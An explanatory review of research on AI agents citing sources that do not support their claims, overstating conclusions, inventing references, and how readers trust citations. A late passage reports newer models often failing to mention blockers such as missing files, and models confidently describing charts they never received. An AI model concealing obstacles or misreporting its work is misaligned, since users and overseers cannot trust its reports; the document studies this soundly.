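A citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations that AI agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. A model acting as judge found that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. A judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%. Medical experts have not yet checked either estimate.

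In one example, an agent wrote that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an article by its ID in PubMed, an index of medical research. The ID belonged to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The claim was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text. A reader who followed the citation would have had good reason to reject it, but not to reject the claim.

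Jeong concludes from the low rate of failed links that biomedical agents rarely fabricate citations. This evidence is weaker than it seems. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so an agent that made up a number would tend to produce a working link to the wrong paper, as GPT-4o often did with DOIs in Linardon's test.

Most unsupported citations are harder to spot than an eye disease study cited for a claim about a vaccine. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for five of the models.

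| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only opened the links and skimmed the pages would find little wrong with any of these reports. The exact rates of support are less certain, partly because automatic checkers often disagree. Each model may also have answered only about 30 of the study's 130 questions, since all the published rates of successful reports are multiples of one thirtieth.

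### Longer research and weaker citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make, from two to 150. Between those limits, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between two and ten calls.

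The researchers attribute this to models mixing up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Their citation scoring may also have contributed. They compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so a claim that correctly combined facts from three pages could fail against all three. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in it. Both rules would lower the scores of longer reports if those reports combine more sources or cite them less often. The starting figures also probably rest on few citations, since a model can't cite much after two calls.

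The result is still a reason not to treat the amount of research as a sign of quality. Whether or not the extra searches were the cause, claims in the longer reports appeared less often on the pages cited for them.

### Confident tone and unsupported statements

In *DeepTRACE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues measured both support and confidence in the same search and research assistants. They put 303 questions to the assistants through the products' public websites, and the results are as of August 2025. Confidence here is a judge model's rating of how certain the answer sounds, not a probability that the assistant states.

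A statement counted as unsupported if it was relevant to the question and none of the listed sources supported it. An answer counted as overconfident if it gave only one side of a debate and had the highest of five possible ratings for confident tone. The researchers scored overconfidence only for the 168 questions on debated subjects, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels.

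| Assistant | Unsupported statements | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, search | 23.1% | 29.5% |
| You.com, search | 30.8% | 19.4% |
| Perplexity, search | 31.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 47.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5, search | 58.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 11.2% |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% | 19.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 0.0% |
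| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 5.6% |

The assistants that sounded most certain had fewer unsupported statements than some others. In Perplexity's search mode, about 98% of one-sided answers received the highest confidence rating, compared with about 9% in its deep research mode, but the share of unsupported statements was three times as high in deep research. Cautious wording is therefore no evidence that a product's claims have sources. These figures are averages for each product, so they don't show whether any one assistant's confident answers were better or worse supported than its cautious ones.

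The wide gap between GPT-5's deep research and the other research modes may be real, but the exact rates are doubtful. The judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels. About 15% of the linked pages could not be read, so a statement whose only source was unreadable could count as unsupported. For three of the seven configurations in the paper's table of newer systems, the percentages of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100, although the definitions don't require this. Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 58% of its citations in the same mode were accurate, unless most of the accurate ones were attached to statements judged irrelevant.

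### Opinions that become facts

An answer can also misrepresent a source without inventing anything. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on a task similar to a journalist's work. They gave the tools up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, and asked questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

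One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12 of 40. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% (two of 15 answers) for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. NotebookLM's lower rate fits the idea that citing passages helps, but with so few answers, the difference could be due to chance.

The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added descriptions that the documents did not support, for example that an article was written for a general audience. They also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok was stated as fact. A simple support check could miss this, because the hearing record contains the senator's words. But the record shows only that the senator holds this opinion, and a journalist needs to know whose opinion it is.

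### Conclusions that lose their qualifications

Research reports often omit the limits on a finding as well as the name of the person who made it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) introduced the term *smoothing* for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One report stated that a technique for training a shared model across hospitals or firms "fundamentally resolves" differences in their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The papers it cited showed that the technique reduces the problem, but that performance still suffers as the data become more different and that attacks on privacy remain possible.

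To detect smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions of each report and searched all the documents it cited twice, once for supporting evidence and once for limits, exceptions and contrary results. A model then grouped the evidence by topic and rated each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). An entailment check against a single source can accept a conclusion that omits findings from the other sources.

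The researchers regard conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. On one of four sets of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Between 2% and 6% of each GPT and Claude model's conclusions scored 4 or more, compared with 35% of Gemini's.

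These rates may be too high. Of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, a human annotator scored only 62% that high. However, two annotators also often disagreed with each other. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the rates.

One likely reason for smoothing is that the assistants open few of the documents they cite. On the same questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458. For the rest, they relied on search results, which in Luna's case were extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract of that length may give a paper's main result but leave out the conditions under which it holds.

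Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited. They also tried instructing the models to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
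| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone helped a little, though the instructions helped somewhat more with Sonnet 5. Together, the two changes removed more than half of the smoothing. The main conclusions often stayed the same but gained the missing conditions. For example, a report on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks had ruled out permanently freezing parts of a model, although some of its own sources showed that freezing can work. The revised report still recommended protecting old knowledge, but listed freezing as one way to do it.

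### Answers about missing files and images

The clearest unsupported answers describe something the model never received. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with the images removed. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The test needs no support checker, because any specific description of a missing chart is unsupported. A correct answer could come only from a guess or from memory of the original paper.

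An agent can also fail to look up material that is available to it. On the hardest questions in Jeong's test, agents stopped using their search tools. Blocking the tools altogether barely changed the score of the model most prone to this.

Newer models still sometimes hide such gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

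Omissions of this kind are hard to catch with either warning sign. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise five contracts and one file is missing. The agent could accurately summarise the other four without mentioning the fifth. Every statement would have a source, and the agent could be justifiably confident in each one. To catch the omission, the user would have to compare the files requested with the files the agent opened. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

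## Studies of readers and records of published errors

Unsupported answers do most of their harm when people believe them, so researchers have tested how readers respond to citations and expressions of doubt. They have also searched published papers for invented references that authors, reviewers and editors failed to catch.

### How citations affect trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. Each group's answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. For some participants, the addresses came from a web search for the answer's text. For others, the researchers picked them at random from earlier participants' questions.

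Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographic differences, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they did not test this difference directly. When they compared uncited answers with answers whose random citations the participant had checked, they found no significant difference in trust.

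The gap of 0.27 points is also hard to explain. A random citation looks the same as a relevant one until the reader moves the mouse over it, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Each check would have had to lower trust by nearly three points to produce that gap, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups. The analysis would underestimate such differences because it treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

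Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated Google's AI search answers to nine questions. The wording of each answer was the same for everyone. Adding links to references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one did not detectably change trust, although any other links in the answer were still valid.

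One of these answers contained a mistake that readers could have caught by checking its source. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI suggested higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Participants still trusted this answer more when it came with links.

Readers seldom open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine assistants. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most of the assistants above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to compare assistants, but the low rate of checking agrees with what Ding and colleagues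 found.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

Li and Aral also tested warnings. They highlighted a statement in green if it had valid references, and in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. The colours described the evidence for a statement, not the model's confidence in it.

Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points. Answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only version caused nearly all of the drop. Readers therefore respond to warnings, but they rated whole answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they doubted the orange statements more than the rest.

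To catch errors, readers must trust wrong answers less than right ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the model's ordinary explanations. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

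| Model and type of question | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so if the researchers applied it as written, it understated the scores of readers who often chose the same round number. Still, the explanations evidently left out much of what readers could have learned from the model's probabilities.

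In the second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations in which the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their estimates followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its token probabilities, by keeping only the ratings for which the two agreed. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A real system would need a good measure of confidence to achieve this, and a model's stated numerical confidence is often a worse measure than token probability.

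Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their choices. A warning helps readers avoid relying on a doubtful answer without giving them a better one. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

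### Giving readers the evidence

A program can make answers easier to check by showing the reader which part of a source to look at. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* includes a small test of this, in which 12 people judged whether answers were correct according to a supplied text. Each person worked with no highlights, with highlights from a model trained for the task, and with highlights from a model without that training.

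| Highlighted sentences | Time per answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| From the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |
| From the untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |

Good highlights saved about 23 seconds per answer, or 14%, but the evidence that they improved accuracy is very weak. The accuracy percentages are consistent with 132 judgements in each condition, or 11 per person. If so, people made only three more correct judgements with good highlights than with no highlights, and nine fewer with poor highlights than with none.

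Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested 162 people on a similar task. Participants checked 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs most similar to the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

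The last two columns below are estimates, worked out from each group's accuracy and how often it accepted answers.

| Help provided | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

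The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who saw an AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers. Those who saw three paragraphs rejected more of the correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a list or summary. On lists and summaries, people who saw the whole article were significantly more accurate than those who saw an AI explanation.

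The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong. An AI that tries to reach the right verdict can be more useful, as it was for the specialists who checked research reports with help from AI agents. The safer design shows readers the evidence itself and makes the full source available when an extract isn't enough.

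### Counting invented references in published papers

Many invented references get past authors and reviewers, who have more reason than most readers to check them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that may not have been peer-reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

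The researchers first removed as many false alarms as they could:

1. A program looked for each title in a large index of scholarly works, allowing for small differences in wording. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed references to things other than academic works, and the program tried again with titles it had read incorrectly. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They counted a reference as real if they found a matching record or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

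Some of the remaining references were real works that the databases lacked or the program had misread. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of invented references without deciding which individual ones were invented. They measured the share that went unmatched before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and treated the later increase as invented references. For example, if 0.5% of references had been unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% were unmatched now, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

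| Collection | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August, and extending these trends to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers extrapolated from a 10% sample of papers.

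The method assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed equally common. If databases had become slower to add new works, the delay would look like a rise in invented references. However, the rate was higher in papers whose wording suggested more use of AI, which supports the researchers' explanation. The method also misses references that combine a real title with false authors, and it could miss a false title that several papers had copied, such as the one Xu and colleagues found.

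Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A reviewer who looked up two or three references in a typical affected paper would probably find nothing wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions passed moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, they checked the published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may overstate the failure of peer review if some of those references were real works missing from the databases, since nobody would have had a reason to remove them.

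Invented references in published papers also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that they could not link to any real publication. A reader who finds such an entry may take it as proof that the work exists.

### Checking references by hand

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) used a slower method that can identify individual invented references. The team started with 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021. Automatic searches and an initial check by hand left 464 suspicious references. In 225 of these, the title was real but the listed authors seemed wrong. In the other 239, the automatic searches could not find the title.

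After repeated searches, the researchers confirmed that only 30 of the suspicious references, about 6%, were invented. These appeared in 14 papers. Many apparent errors came from the publisher's database rather than the paper, such as a record that split the surname "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

All 30 invented references were in papers from 2025 and 2026, which supports the view that language models are the main cause. At the field's Technical Symposium, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers checked only the references their searches had picked out and counted only those with clearly false details.

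Thirteen of the 30 references had no corresponding publication. The others combined a real title with false authors, so the audit by Zhao and colleagues would have counted them as real. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but named three prominent researchers who had not written it. A reader who followed the link would find a real paper and might not notice that the authors were different.

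One 2025 paper had seven invented references and still passed peer review. The published record doesn't show whether any of its reviewers looked them up.

### How invented decisions reached a court

Court records can show more of what happened, as the judge's order in *Mata v. Avianca* does. Schwartz researched and wrote the filing, which cited invented decisions, but he was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the decisions. LoDuca submitted text that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT when the judge ordered him to produce copies. The judge later fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

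LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT. The opposing side had a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the filing and caught the errors, but most published papers have no such opponent.

The case is also unusual because the court demanded an explanation, and a transcript shows which tool was used and how certain it sounded. A published reference doesn't include this information, so Denny and colleagues could prove that a reference was false, but not which program had produced it or whether the author had ignored a warning that it might not exist. Such records therefore can't show how often a model's stated confidence would have revealed the error.

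*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI hallucinations caused trouble for governments. Such a list cannot show how common these errors are, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and documents prepared with AI that contained no mistakes.

An error rate for AI-generated references can't be calculated even from the large audit, because nobody knows how many references came from AI. If AI supplied 2% of the references on arXiv in August 2025, an overall invention rate of 0.39% would mean that about a fifth of the AI's references were invented. If it supplied 20%, about 2% of its references would have been invented. Both figures would leave out invented references that authors caught before posting their papers.
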